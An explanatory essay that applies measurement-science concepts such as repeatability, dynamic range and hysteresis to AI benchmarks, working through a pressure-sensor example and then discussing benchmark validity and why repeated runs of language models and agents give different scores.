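# AI benchmarks as measuring instruments: repeatability, dynamic range and hysteresis

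## What do engineers measure when they characterise an instrument?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release new language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers, customers and governments treat the scores as a measure of what a model can do. Engineers who build physical instruments have long had a standard way to state how far a reading can be trusted. The data sheet of a pressure sensor gives its range, how much its readings scatter, how they change with temperature, and how much they differ at the same pressure depending on whether the pressure is rising or falling. Some of these properties carry over to benchmarks fairly directly and others hardly at all, and we need the exact engineering definitions to tell which.

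Most of the definitions come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard dictionary of the science of measurement. Engineers call it the VIM, after its French title. Eight international organisations maintain it through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), and one of them, the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distributes the third edition (2012).

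### Six readings from a pressure sensor

A pressure sensor covers 0 to 100 kilopascals (kPa), where 100 kPa is roughly atmospheric pressure at sea level. Inside it, pressure bends a thin metal diaphragm, a strain gauge turns the bend into a small voltage, and electronics amplify the voltage and show it as a number with two decimals. A technician connects the sensor to a reference source that supplies exactly 50 kPa and notes the reading. She releases the pressure and raises it to 50 kPa again, repeating this until she has five readings: 49.94, 49.96, 49.95, 49.93 and 49.97 kPa. Then she raises the pressure to 100 kPa and lowers it back to 50 kPa, and the sensor shows 50.05 kPa.

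The two levels, 49.95 rising and 50.05 falling, follow an illustration in *Hysteresis in pressure calibration* (Laurila, 2025), an article by an employee of a company that makes calibrators. The scatter around the lower level is invented for the arithmetic. Six numbers are enough to work out much of the sensor's data sheet.

### What the reading is supposed to be a reading of

The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, which can differ from the quantity the instrument measures. In the VIM's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the rod is in a room at 23 °C. Even a perfect ruler gives the wrong answer because the rod has expanded, so the engineer has to correct for the expansion. Measuring can also disturb the object. For example, a voltmeter that draws current lowers the voltage of the battery it is testing. No description of a measurand is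 complete, and the uncertainty this causes is called definitional uncertainty. It is the minimum measurement uncertainty that any instrument can achieve.

An influence quantity is something other than the measurand that changes the reading. More exactly, it leaves the measured quantity alone and alters the relation between the reading and the result. The temperature of a micrometer is an influence quantity when the micrometer measures a rod, whereas the temperature of the rod itself can belong to the definition of the measurand. In the pressure sensor, the usual culprit is again temperature, since a warmer diaphragm is slightly less stiff and bends further under the same pressure. (A companion JCGM guide on measurement uncertainty uses the term more broadly, for anything that affects either the instrument or the object.)

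Calibration relates the instrument's display to the measurand. In OIML's two-step definition, the technician first applies known values from a measurement standard and records what the instrument shows, with the uncertainty of both, then uses that record to convert later readings into results. The example sensor reads 0.05 low at 50 kPa when the pressure is rising, so calibration would add 0.05 to that reading. Turning a screw until the display shows the right number is a separate operation called adjustment, and the instrument usually needs recalibrating afterwards. The standard itself needs calibrating against a better standard, and so on in an unbroken chain up to a reference such as the definition of the unit. Metrologists call this traceability.

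### Scatter

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator measures the same thing again within a short time, using the same procedure and equipment in the same place and conditions. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the place, the operator and the measuring system all differ. Part 1 of the international standard ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), lists five things that make results vary: the operator, the equipment, its calibration, the environment and the time between measurements. Results vary least under repeatability conditions, when all five are held constant, and most under reproducibility conditions, when all five vary. Intermediate cases include one laboratory repeating a test over several months.

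The mean of the five rising readings is 49.95 kPa. The deviations from it are −0.01, 0.01, 0, −0.02 and 0.02, and their squares add up to 0.0010. Dividing by four, one less than the number of readings, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.016 kPa.

A standard deviation is an awkward tool for someone holding two readings that disagree and wondering whether the disagreement means anything. For that purpose the standard has the repeatability limit, written r: under repeatability conditions, two single results should differ by no more than r in 95% of cases. ISO (1994) derives it in Part 6 as follows. If each reading has a standard deviation σ and the readings are independent, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of σ√2. For a normal distribution, 95% of values fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. So the limit is 1.96 × √2 × σ, or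 2.77σ, which the standard rounds to

r = 2.8σ

because it is meant as a rule of thumb for people who are not statisticians. For the sensor, r = 2.8 × 0.0158 = 0.044 kPa. The two most distant rising readings, 49.93 and 49.97, are 0.04 apart and so give no cause for suspicion. The reproducibility limit has the same form, with the standard deviation across laboratories in place of the one within a laboratory.

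Averaging tightens the limit. For the means of two groups with n₁ and n₂ readings, ISO gives a critical difference of

2.8σ × √(1/(2n₁) + 1/(2n₂))

With five readings in each group this comes to 0.020 kPa, less than half the limit for single readings.

These formulas depend on two conditions. The first is that σ is known from a large experiment. ISO warns that when fewer than 30 laboratories have taken part, the true probability may differ considerably from 95%. Five readings on one bench provide much less data than that, so 0.044 is a rough figure. The second condition is independence, which under the standard means that no earlier result on the same or a similar object may influence a later one. The technician met this condition as far as she could by letting the pressure out and starting again from below each time.

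The noise floor is the spread of readings when nothing being measured has changed. In a sensor like this one, it comes mainly from electronic noise, the random motion of charge in the gauge and the amplifier. The figure of 0.016 kPa is probably a slightly high estimate of it, because it also includes any variation from pumping the pressure up again five times. Engineers use the term "noise floor", but the third edition of the VIM has no entry for it. The closest VIM term is null measurement uncertainty, the zone around zero in which nobody can tell a very small quantity from noise.

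The VIM defines resolution as the smallest change in the measured quantity that causes a perceptible change in the reading. It separately defines the resolution of a display, which for this sensor is 0.01 kPa. With the pressure at the same 50 kPa, the readings vary over a range of 0.04 kPa, so the technician can't conclude anything from a difference of 0.01 kPa between two single readings. For comparing two objects, what matters is the smallest difference the instrument can reliably show, which is much closer to the repeatability limit than to the last digit of the display. When the objects are language models, "resolution" has this stricter meaning of the smallest difference between two models that a benchmark can reliably show.

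### Range

The measuring interval is the set of values that an instrument can measure with a specified uncertainty under defined conditions. A display may go on showing numbers well outside this interval, but the specified uncertainty doesn't apply to them. The example sensor saturates, or clips, above 100 kPa because the amplifier has reached its highest output voltage or the diaphragm has hit a mechanical stop. Pressures of 105 kPa and 120 kPa therefore produce the same reading, which correctly shows that the pressure is high but not which of the two is higher.

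Dynamic range is the ratio of the largest to the smallest value that the instrument can measure. Saturation normally limits the top of the range and noise the bottom. With full scale at 100 kPa and noise at 0.0158 kPa, the ratio is about 6,300 to 1. Engineers often express it in decibels, which for a pressure or a voltage means twenty times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, here 76 decibels. Digital electronics can also limit the range. A 12-bit converter has 4,096 levels, so across 100 kPa it would move in steps of 0.024 kPa, which is coarser than the noise and too coarse to have produced the five readings.

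The result depends on how engineers define the lower end. If they count a pressure as measurable only when it is ten times the noise, the same sensor has a dynamic range of 630 to 1, or 56 decibels. A ratio also doesn't show where the range lies. *Measurement Accuracy*, a chapter in the water measurement manual of the Bureau of Reclamation, a US water agency, points out that neither the ratio of a flow meter's highest to lowest flow nor the difference between them defines its range unless one of those two flows is also known.

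A meaningful dynamic range also requires a quantity whose ratios have meaning. Pressure qualifies, since 80 kPa is twice 40 kPa. Rockwell hardness is what the VIM calls an ordinal quantity. It ranks metals from softer to harder, but differences and ratios between hardness numbers have no physical meaning, so a dynamic range calculated from them has none either.

### Change over time and dependence on history

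Drift is a gradual change in readings while the measurand stays the same. OIML restricts it to changes in the instrument itself, so a shift caused by a known influence quantity does not count. If the technician applied the same 50 kPa at the same room temperature a year later and got an average of 49.80, she would attribute the drop of 0.15 to drift. Drift is caused by ageing, as metal creeps under repeated load and electronic components change in value.

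Hysteresis is the difference between an instrument's readings at the same input when that input is reached from below and from above. The definition most relevant to process instruments is in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) dictionary entry *hysteresis* (2018), which cites the standard IEC 61298 as its source. It defines hysteresis as the difference between consecutive upscale and downscale outputs at the same test point within a single test cycle. In the example, the falling reading is 50.05 kPa and the mean of the rising readings is 49.95 kPa, so the hysteresis is 0.10 kPa, or 0.1% of full scale.

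A gap of 0.10 kPa is more than twice the repeatability limit of 0.044 kPa, so scatter is a poor explanation for it. The comparison is slightly loose because the limit applies to two single readings, and one side here is a mean of five. The formula for group means gives a threshold of 0.034 kPa, which rises to about 0.048 kPa after allowing for a standard deviation estimated from only five readings. Strictly, the IEC definition compares the falling reading with the rising reading from the same cycle. Depending on which of the five that was, the gap is between 0.08 and 0.12 kPa, which is still above all three thresholds.

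Something other than hysteresis could still explain the difference. Laurila points out that a slow instrument will read low on the way up and high on the way down if the technician does not wait for it to settle, and that poor repeatability can look similar in a single cycle. He recommends running several full cycles, so the single falling reading in the example would be weak evidence in a real workshop. He also warns against overshooting, because a technician who pumps past 50 and lets the pressure fall back has approached the point from the wrong side and lost part of the effect.

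True hysteresis mostly has mechanical causes. Parts that rub together stop slightly short of their correct position, whichever way they were moving, and a bent diaphragm does not spring back along quite the same path, an effect engineers call elastic lag. Dirt can add to the friction. The Bureau of Reclamation notes that hysteresis can keep getting worse as parts wear.

Averaging repeated readings taken in the same direction reduces noise but not hysteresis. With more rising readings, the mean gets closer to 49.95, not 50. A single calibration correction doesn't help either, because the rising readings need 0.05 added and the falling ones need 0.05 subtracted. Someone who took equal numbers of both would find an average error of zero and might pass the sensor as perfect. To detect hysteresis, engineers have to control the order of the inputs.

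The online VIM, JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, has 144 entries, and none is for hysteresis or dynamic range. Sensor engineers use both terms, and dynamic range is equally common in electronics and audio. The closest VIM term to hysteresis is dead band, the widest interval through which the measured quantity can move in both directions without a detectable change in the reading. Laurila uses "deadband" differently, for the deliberate gap between the opening and closing points of a pressure switch, which people often mistake for hysteresis. The next edition of the VIM seems unlikely to add hysteresis or dynamic range. At JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) the committee decided to put a fourth edition to a vote, and the contents list of the draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), has no entry for either. Anyone who applies these two terms to a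 new kind of instrument therefore has no general definition to use, only definitions that engineers wrote for particular hardware.

### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets its internal numbers, called weights, which don't change in ordinary use. The model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare one splits into several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every possible next token. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs.

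The pick normally involves chance, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how much. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. By convention, at a temperature of zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which in principle removes chance. The name comes from a formula in physics and does not refer to the computer's physical temperature.

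The prompt is the text that goes into the model. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, including the instructions, the question, any documents, the earlier conversation, and the reply as it grows. In current models it is often hundreds of thousands of tokens.

A benchmark is a set of items, each a single task or question. An item may be a multiple-choice chemistry question with four options, or a piece of faulty software with a set of tests that the repaired version has to pass. The score is usually the percentage of items that the model gets right, so on a benchmark of 500 items it moves in steps of 0.2 percentage points, much as the sensor's display moves in steps of 0.01 kPa.

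The harness is the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run a benchmark on a model. It adds instructions to each question, sets the temperature and the maximum length of the reply, controls whether the model can use a calculator or run code, and extracts the final answer from the reply, which may include several pages of reasoning. If the right answer is a letter or a number, the harness simply compares the model's answer with it. Essays, summaries and open-ended advice have no single right answer, so the harness often passes the reply to a judge model, a second language model that marks it. The model, the items, the harness and sometimes the judge all contribute to one score, so it is not obvious which of them corresponds to the pressure sensor.

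An ordinary call to a language model, meaning one prompt in and one reply out, retains nothing from earlier calls and does not change the weights, which matters for hysteresis. A chatbot appears to remember the conversation because the application sends the whole conversation again with every new message. Products that recall a user's preferences from last month store notes and insert them into the prompt. Any history that affects the reply in an ordinary call is therefore text in the prompt, which an experimenter can inspect, reorder or leave out. The diaphragm of a pressure sensor, by contrast, carries a trace of the last pressure in the metal, which a technician cannot read off or delete.

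## When a model sits a benchmark, what is the instrument and what is measured?

A pressure sensor is clearly distinct from the pressure it measures. With a benchmark, evaluators can assign the roles of instrument and measured object in three ways. Their choice affects whether they treat scatter in the results as a fault to reduce or as a property of the object to report.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, gives a general formula for a reading:

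z = g(q, s, e) + ε

Here z is the reading, q the true quantity, s the state of the instrument, e the environment and ε the error. For the pressure sensor, q is the pressure and s includes the wear on the diaphragm. For a benchmark run, the evaluator first has to decide whether the model belongs in q or in s.

### Three ways to assign the parts

Most evaluators treat the benchmark and its harness as the instrument and the model as the object being measured. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argued for taking this literally. They pointed out that other sciences report an instrument's precision and resolution along with the result, while AI researchers often compare two systems on a dataset without checking whether it can measure such a small difference. Their test case was WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs, each rated for similarity from 0 to 10 by 13 to 16 people.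 An AI system rates the same pairs, and its score is the rank correlation between its ratings and the human averages, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Some of this instrument's noise comes from disagreement among the people whose ratings make up the answer key. Individual ratings for the pair "precedent" and "antecedent" ran from 0 to 9.5. Four published systems had scored 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841 against the average ratings. When Welty and colleagues compared each system with one rater at a time, a single system's correlations had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.13, while the four systems' means ran only from 0.498 to 0.562. No two systems differed significantly, so Welty and colleagues concluded that the benchmark could not distinguish them.

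That conclusion is probably too strong. The published test statistics match a test that treats two systems' correlations as independent samples, but both correlations depend on the same raters, and an eccentric rater lowers every system's score together. When the team collected two new sets of ratings, both ranked the four systems in the same order, but the scores fell a long way. The best system dropped from 0.841 to 0.670 on one of the new sets, below the worst system's original score, so comparing scores across sets of ratings would have given the wrong ranking.

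The instrument is harder to separate from the object being measured when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. Part of the harness, usually called the scaffold, then controls how the model searches, uses tools and recovers from errors. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats the model alone as the subject of a knowledge test, but the model plus its scaffold as the subject of an agent test. If the model alone were treated as the subject of an agent test, the estimate of its ability would partly reflect the scaffold.

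The model can also be part of the instrument. *Estimating the repeatability and reproducibility of an AI-embedded measuring device* (2025), a conference paper from the road builder Colas and Cergy Paris University, is about a device that inspects road markings with a standard camera and an AI model. The device measures the road, and the model is one of its components, like the strain gauge in a pressure sensor. The usual accuracy scores for such models do not guarantee that the device will work at a new site, so the paper proposes a way to estimate the device's repeatability and reproducibility, drawing on ISO 5725.

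*Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out the statistical model behind that standard. Result j from laboratory i is

Yᵢⱼ = μ + Lᵢ + Eᵢⱼ

where μ is the general mean, Lᵢ is the laboratory's own deviation from it and Eᵢⱼ is the error left over when one laboratory repeats the test. The variance of E is the repeatability variance. Adding the variance of L gives the reproducibility variance. For a camera device, different vehicles or cameras could play the part of the laboratories. Manufacturers use a related method called gauge R&R, in which "reproducibility" means the variance of L alone, so figures from the two traditions are not directly comparable.

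*Uncertainty-quantified Pulse Signal Recovery from Facial Video using Regularized Stochastic Interpolants* (2026) applies gauge R&R to a neural network that reads a person's pulse from video of the face. Most of the variation came from real differences between the things measured and the least from repeatability, as one would hope with a good gauge. But the researchers tested a single example, picked because they already knew the network's heart rate for it was accurate, so the result is weak evidence about harder recordings.

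A judge model is also an instrument. It measures another model's replies, so any inconsistency in its judgments adds noise to that model's score. If someone benchmarks the judge, the judge becomes the object being measured. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) assesses judge models as instruments, using concepts that social scientists apply to questionnaires.

### When scatter is noise and when it is a finding

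Suppose we show a model the same photograph of a worn centre line ten times, and it answers "worn" seven times. A road inspector using the model will call the three wrong answers instrument noise, since the road did not change. An evaluator using the photograph as a benchmark item will say the model has roughly a 70% chance of getting it right, which is a property of the model. In the formula, the inspector puts the variation in s or ε, and the evaluator puts it in q.

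The inspector and the evaluator should also handle noise differently. The inspector can get a better sensor by asking five times per photograph and taking the majority answer, which will be right 84% of the time if the answers are independent and each has a 70% chance of being right. If the evaluator did the same, the score on this item would rise from 70% to 84%, but it would be a correct measurement of a different object, the model plus a voting system. To reduce noise without changing the object, the evaluator has to average the scores of repeated runs instead of combining the answers.

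Some researchers want evaluators to report the inconsistency itself. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that evaluations should treat reliability as an objective in its own right. It applies twelve reliability metrics, adapted from safety-critical engineering, to more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, and describes the findings as preliminary. The argument seems right for anyone deciding whether to use a model, because a customer normally gets one answer rather than an average of ten.

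Similarly, readings taken at different times may differ because the method is inconsistent or because the object has changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of a person's height. If it varies by several inches from one day to the next, the method is at fault, perhaps because the person sometimes wears shoes. If it falls slowly over decades, the method may be fine, because people get shorter as they age. Scatter alone does not show which has happened, so the evaluator needs a separate reason to believe that the object stayed the same.

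### Accuracy on what?

Evaluators who agree that the model is the object being measured still have to choose the measurand, the quantity they want to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the potential items similar to those.

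The same score can be exact as a measure of benchmark accuracy but uncertain as an estimate of generalised accuracy. Suppose a model gets the same 83 items right every time it takes a 100-item benchmark. Its benchmark accuracy is 83%, and repeating the run gives no new information. Its generalised accuracy is less certain, because a different 100 questions of the same kind might have given 79% or 88%.

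Evaluators commonly calculate an error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, this works for generalised accuracy but gives too wide a range for benchmark accuracy. The report covers 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalised accuracy, so the evidence can strongly support the claim that model A beats model B on those particular questions without establishing it for similar science questions.

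Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. It gives narrower error bars for generalised accuracy but requires more assumptions. It also separates two sources of variation that can't be seen in a percentage. The language models averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning problems, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether logical statements are valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent on each individual question, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

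With right-or-wrong scoring, those two findings are closely linked. If a model has a chance pᵢ of answering question i correctly, and its average over the questions is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) within questions

An average of 83% fixes the left side at 0.14, so more inconsistency within questions means less difference between them. At one extreme, a model always gets the same 83 items right, and at the other, it has an 83% chance on every item and its score changes from run to run. NIST's own calculation uses a transformed scale, on which the trade-off need not be exact.

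Generalised accuracy is usually the more useful of the two, since few people care about those particular questions for their own sake. But it is harder to define, which introduces definitional uncertainty. For example, if a steel disc is very slightly oval, a good enough micrometer shows a different diameter in each direction, and a better micrometer can't settle which one is "the" diameter. Whoever ordered the measurement has to add detail, such as specifying the average over all directions. JCGM notes that any change in the descriptive detail leads to another definitional uncertainty.

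"Accuracy on these 100 items" leaves open the wording of the prompt, the sampling temperature and whether the model may run code, though specifying the harness removes most of that uncertainty. "Accuracy on items like these" leaves open what counts as similar. If the items come from American school mathematics competitions, the wider class might or might not include competitions elsewhere, or the same problems in Hindi. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a comparable problem in measuring how far a model repeats its training data word for word. A match might have to be 30 tokens long or 50, and a translation might or might not count. Each choice defines a different measurand, and repeating the test does not help in choosing between them.

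### What a benchmark lacks

The technician in the pressure example had a source that supplied exactly 50 kPa. An evaluator has no unit of ability, no reference model with a certified ability, and no way to raise a model's ability to a set level and lower it again.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares safety benchmarks to thermometers, whose scales rest on physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. It argues that safety scores fail to track real-world harm if they have not been calibrated against outcomes in the field.

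In many benchmarks, the answer key is the nearest thing to a reference standard. Welty and colleagues liken the human ratings in WordSim-353 to the original metre rod, but their fresh ratings show that it was a poor standard. The average similarity rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, and the standard deviation for "Maradona" and "football" rose from 1.13 to 3.56. They attribute such changes largely to time, since some of the people named had faded from public attention. A mathematics benchmark avoids this problem because correct answers stay correct, but its key is still a standard only for the answers, not for a model's ability.

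In July 2026 NIST launched a programme of standardised, independent tests on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. Shared tests should make scores easier to compare, but they don't provide a known reference value to calibrate against.

A percentage of items answered correctly is not a unit of ability. A rise from 45% to 50% and a rise from 94% to 99% are both five points, but they may not be equal improvements. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) classes a leaderboard as an ordinal scale, like Rockwell hardness. Statistical models from educational testing could in principle give an interval scale, on which distances have meaning but the zero is arbitrary. Training time and energy use are on ratio scales, but they don't measure ability.

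Evaluators can deliberately make a model worse, such as by limiting how much it may write before answering, and check that its score falls. They then know that the model got worse, but not by how much. Such gaps in knowledge are much smaller when the model is the sensor. For example, a road inspector can measure a stretch of markings with conventional equipment and compare the result with the camera's reading.

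### Physics, psychology or neither

Perrier argues for a formal measurement theory of AI despite these gaps. Reliability engineering and quantitative risk analysis offer powerful mathematical tools, but these require variables with known scale types. Without such variables, evaluation results can't be compared. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that current risk assessments are generally not standardised, repeatable or precise enough, and that better metrology should reduce the need for large safety margins.

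Perrier would start from a relation such as "is at least as capable as" and ask whether it satisfies certain axioms, including transitivity. Transitivity requires that if A is more capable than B, and B than C, then A is more capable than C. If the axioms hold, we can prove that a numerical scale exists and identify its type. But they may well not hold. Suppose models A, B and C place in that order on coding, in the order B, C, A on law, and in the order C, A, B on chemistry. A beats B on two subjects out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so "better on most subjects" is not transitive. Averaging the scores would restore an order, but the order could depend on how much weight each subject gets. Perrier concedes that a single scale of capability might not exist and suggests partial or multi-dimensional orderings instead.

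Many social scientists think psychological testing is the better model. They call something that can't be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status, a "construct", and use "construct validity" for how well a measurement captures it. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision in statistics, and validity to freedom from bias. They cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, an obvious failure of reliability. Income, by contrast, may be easy to measure repeatably, but its validity as a measure of socioeconomic status is limited because it ranks a wealthy artist with low earnings too low.

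Wallach and colleagues apply this to AI in four levels: a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, an instrument and the resulting numbers. They complain that AI researchers often go straight from the concept to the instrument. Two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, are based on different ideas of mathematical reasoning, one about problem-solving and the other about contributions to research. On some mathematics benchmarks, scores also correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning, and repeating the test would not reveal this fault. Welty and colleagues, who were interested in metrology, did not find the concept of validity there and also turned to psychometrics for it.

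Wallach and colleagues answer the objection that existing benchmarks "kind of work" by arguing that this is no longer enough as AI systems spread into real-world use. They also argue that checking measurements against labelled data, which some objectors say they already do, covers only one narrow kind of validity. Social scientists also tend to check validity narrowly when they use language models to measure social concepts. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined papers in eight leading journals and found that a single aspect of construct validity dominated their checks.

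A harder objection is that psychologists developed their tests for people. NIST found that the difficulty labels question writers gave the GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how difficult they were for the 22 models. Wallach and colleagues accept the general point and warn against simply giving human tests to machines. They want to borrow the procedure for defining and checking a measure.

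The two camps are closer than their labels suggest, since Perrier would use metrology for hardware and mostly psychometrics for behaviour. They differ more over where to begin. Wallach and colleagues seem to have the better case for starting with definitions, because nobody can test whether "more capable" is transitive before saying what it means. Perrier does allow for another route, in which researchers first find the dimensions through statistical analysis of many results and then define them.

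Other critics doubt the comparison with instruments altogether. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks, unlike rulers and scales, measure abstract constructs that have no definite metric. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, goes further and argues that benchmarks shape what models appear to be. In May 2022, Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google model, about the importance of family and got divergent answers when the wording changed slightly. Pressure exists whether or not a sensor measures it, but a model whose answer depends on the phrasing may have no settled attitude to measure. In that case, terms such as "noise floor" and "repeatability limit" would wrongly imply that a precise quantity lies behind the scores.

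Johnson's own work partly answers the criticism. It includes a benchmark of values that averages over many phrasings and reports a distribution of answers, which proved more reliable than single prompts. A benchmark can therefore be useful even when a model's answer to one prompt is unstable. Treating benchmarks as instruments can also expose false precision, as when Welty and colleagues questioned rankings that depended on the second decimal place. The critics are still right that an error bar covers only the errors someone has thought to include. A mathematics score of 83%, give or take one point, can measure benchmark accuracy precisely but mathematical reasoning poorly. An evaluator can show that the score is repeatable without deciding what reasoning is, but claiming that one model reasons better than another also requires evidence that the score is a valid measure of reasoning.

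## How much does a score change when the same test is run again?

An evaluator can find a benchmark's repeatability by running the same model on the same items through the same harness several times and measuring how much the scores vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports such a test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in real software that an AI agent has to repair. The standard deviation of the score was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. The top models on such benchmarks are often only a few points apart, so variation of this size can change their order.

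Neither the items nor the model's weights change between runs, so the scatter must come from the way the software produces each reply.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. At any sampling temperature above zero, the software picks each token by chance. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, illustrates this with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The software lays these end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so the third token covers 0.30 to 0.60. It then draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.45, it picks the third token. The number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the software would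 pick the same tokens every time.

The probabilities are not exactly the same every time because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The chips that run language models usually keep more digits, but they add thousands of products for each internal value and pass the results through dozens of layers.

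Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that varying server load is "the primary reason" the same input can produce different replies (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2025). To save time, a server processes requests from different customers together in a batch. The low-level routines on the chip, called kernels, split up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A kernel may add the terms in sequence, or it may cut the sum into pieces, add each piece separately and then combine the partial sums, according to *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making replies repeatable. The rounding in one customer's reply therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The company concluded that this affects other kinds of processor as well as graphics chips. It argued that the more common explanation, that the chip does many additions in parallel and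 they finish in a random order, is mostly wrong. Most of the individual operations give the same result each time for the same input, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the company's post, explains.

Mixture-of-experts models depend on the batch in another way. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and each sub-network has limited capacity. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking that a provider is running the model it advertises, other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks a token passes through.

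A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied for first place. If one token scores 14.2031 and another 14.2030, a change of 0.0002 can reverse their order, and at a temperature of zero the software then picks the other token. The model continues from that token, so the rest of the reply can differ completely. A temperature of zero removes the random draw but not the rounding differences. In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. With kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

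Some software for running models on servers now includes such kernels (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026), but they guarantee identical replies only on a fixed set-up. Changing the type or number of chips, or the numerical format, can still alter the replies and accuracy of models that reason at length.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured how much benchmark scores change between repeated runs. In February 2025 they ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. On some sets, the best and worst of a model's ten runs were 5 to 15 points apart. GPT-4o had a median score of 69% on 100 college mathematics questions. It chose the same option in all ten runs on half of those questions, but it did not write ten identical replies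 to any of them.

Their paper also reports a much larger gap, about 70 points, between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy. The best possible score counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst possible score counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. No single run is likely to be lucky or unlucky on every question, so this gap is a poor guide to how far a published score might be off. The 15-point figure is the relevant one, and it is an extreme from 80 combinations of model, question set and prompting style.

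Atil and colleagues got the same results every time when they ran one of the smaller models on their own machine with no speed optimisations. That fits the batching explanation, although they could only speculate about what happened inside the commercial services. All five models are now old, but the problem probably persists, because longer replies were less stable in this experiment and current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

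### Agents, tools and machines

An agent's replies become actions, such as opening a file or running a search, and the results of those actions go into the next prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same repair to the web framework Django. The model's output first differed at the 94th token, where it wrote "let me search" in the first run and "let me check" in the second. In the first run, it looked in a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

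The full experiment covered three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, with ten runs of all 500 tasks for each combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the scatter in scores for any agent, and increased it for some. It only delayed the first difference between two runs. With a model called DeepSWE, for example, the median position of that difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th. These figures may not carry over exactly to other agents, because the models were open-weight and well behind the current best, and the scaffolds kept the agent's full history, whereas many commercial products shorten or summarise it.

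The computer an agent works on also affects its score. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The company kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the available memory and processing power, from the exact amount specified for each task to no limit. The share of attempts that failed because of infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points. On SWE-bench, giving the agent five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

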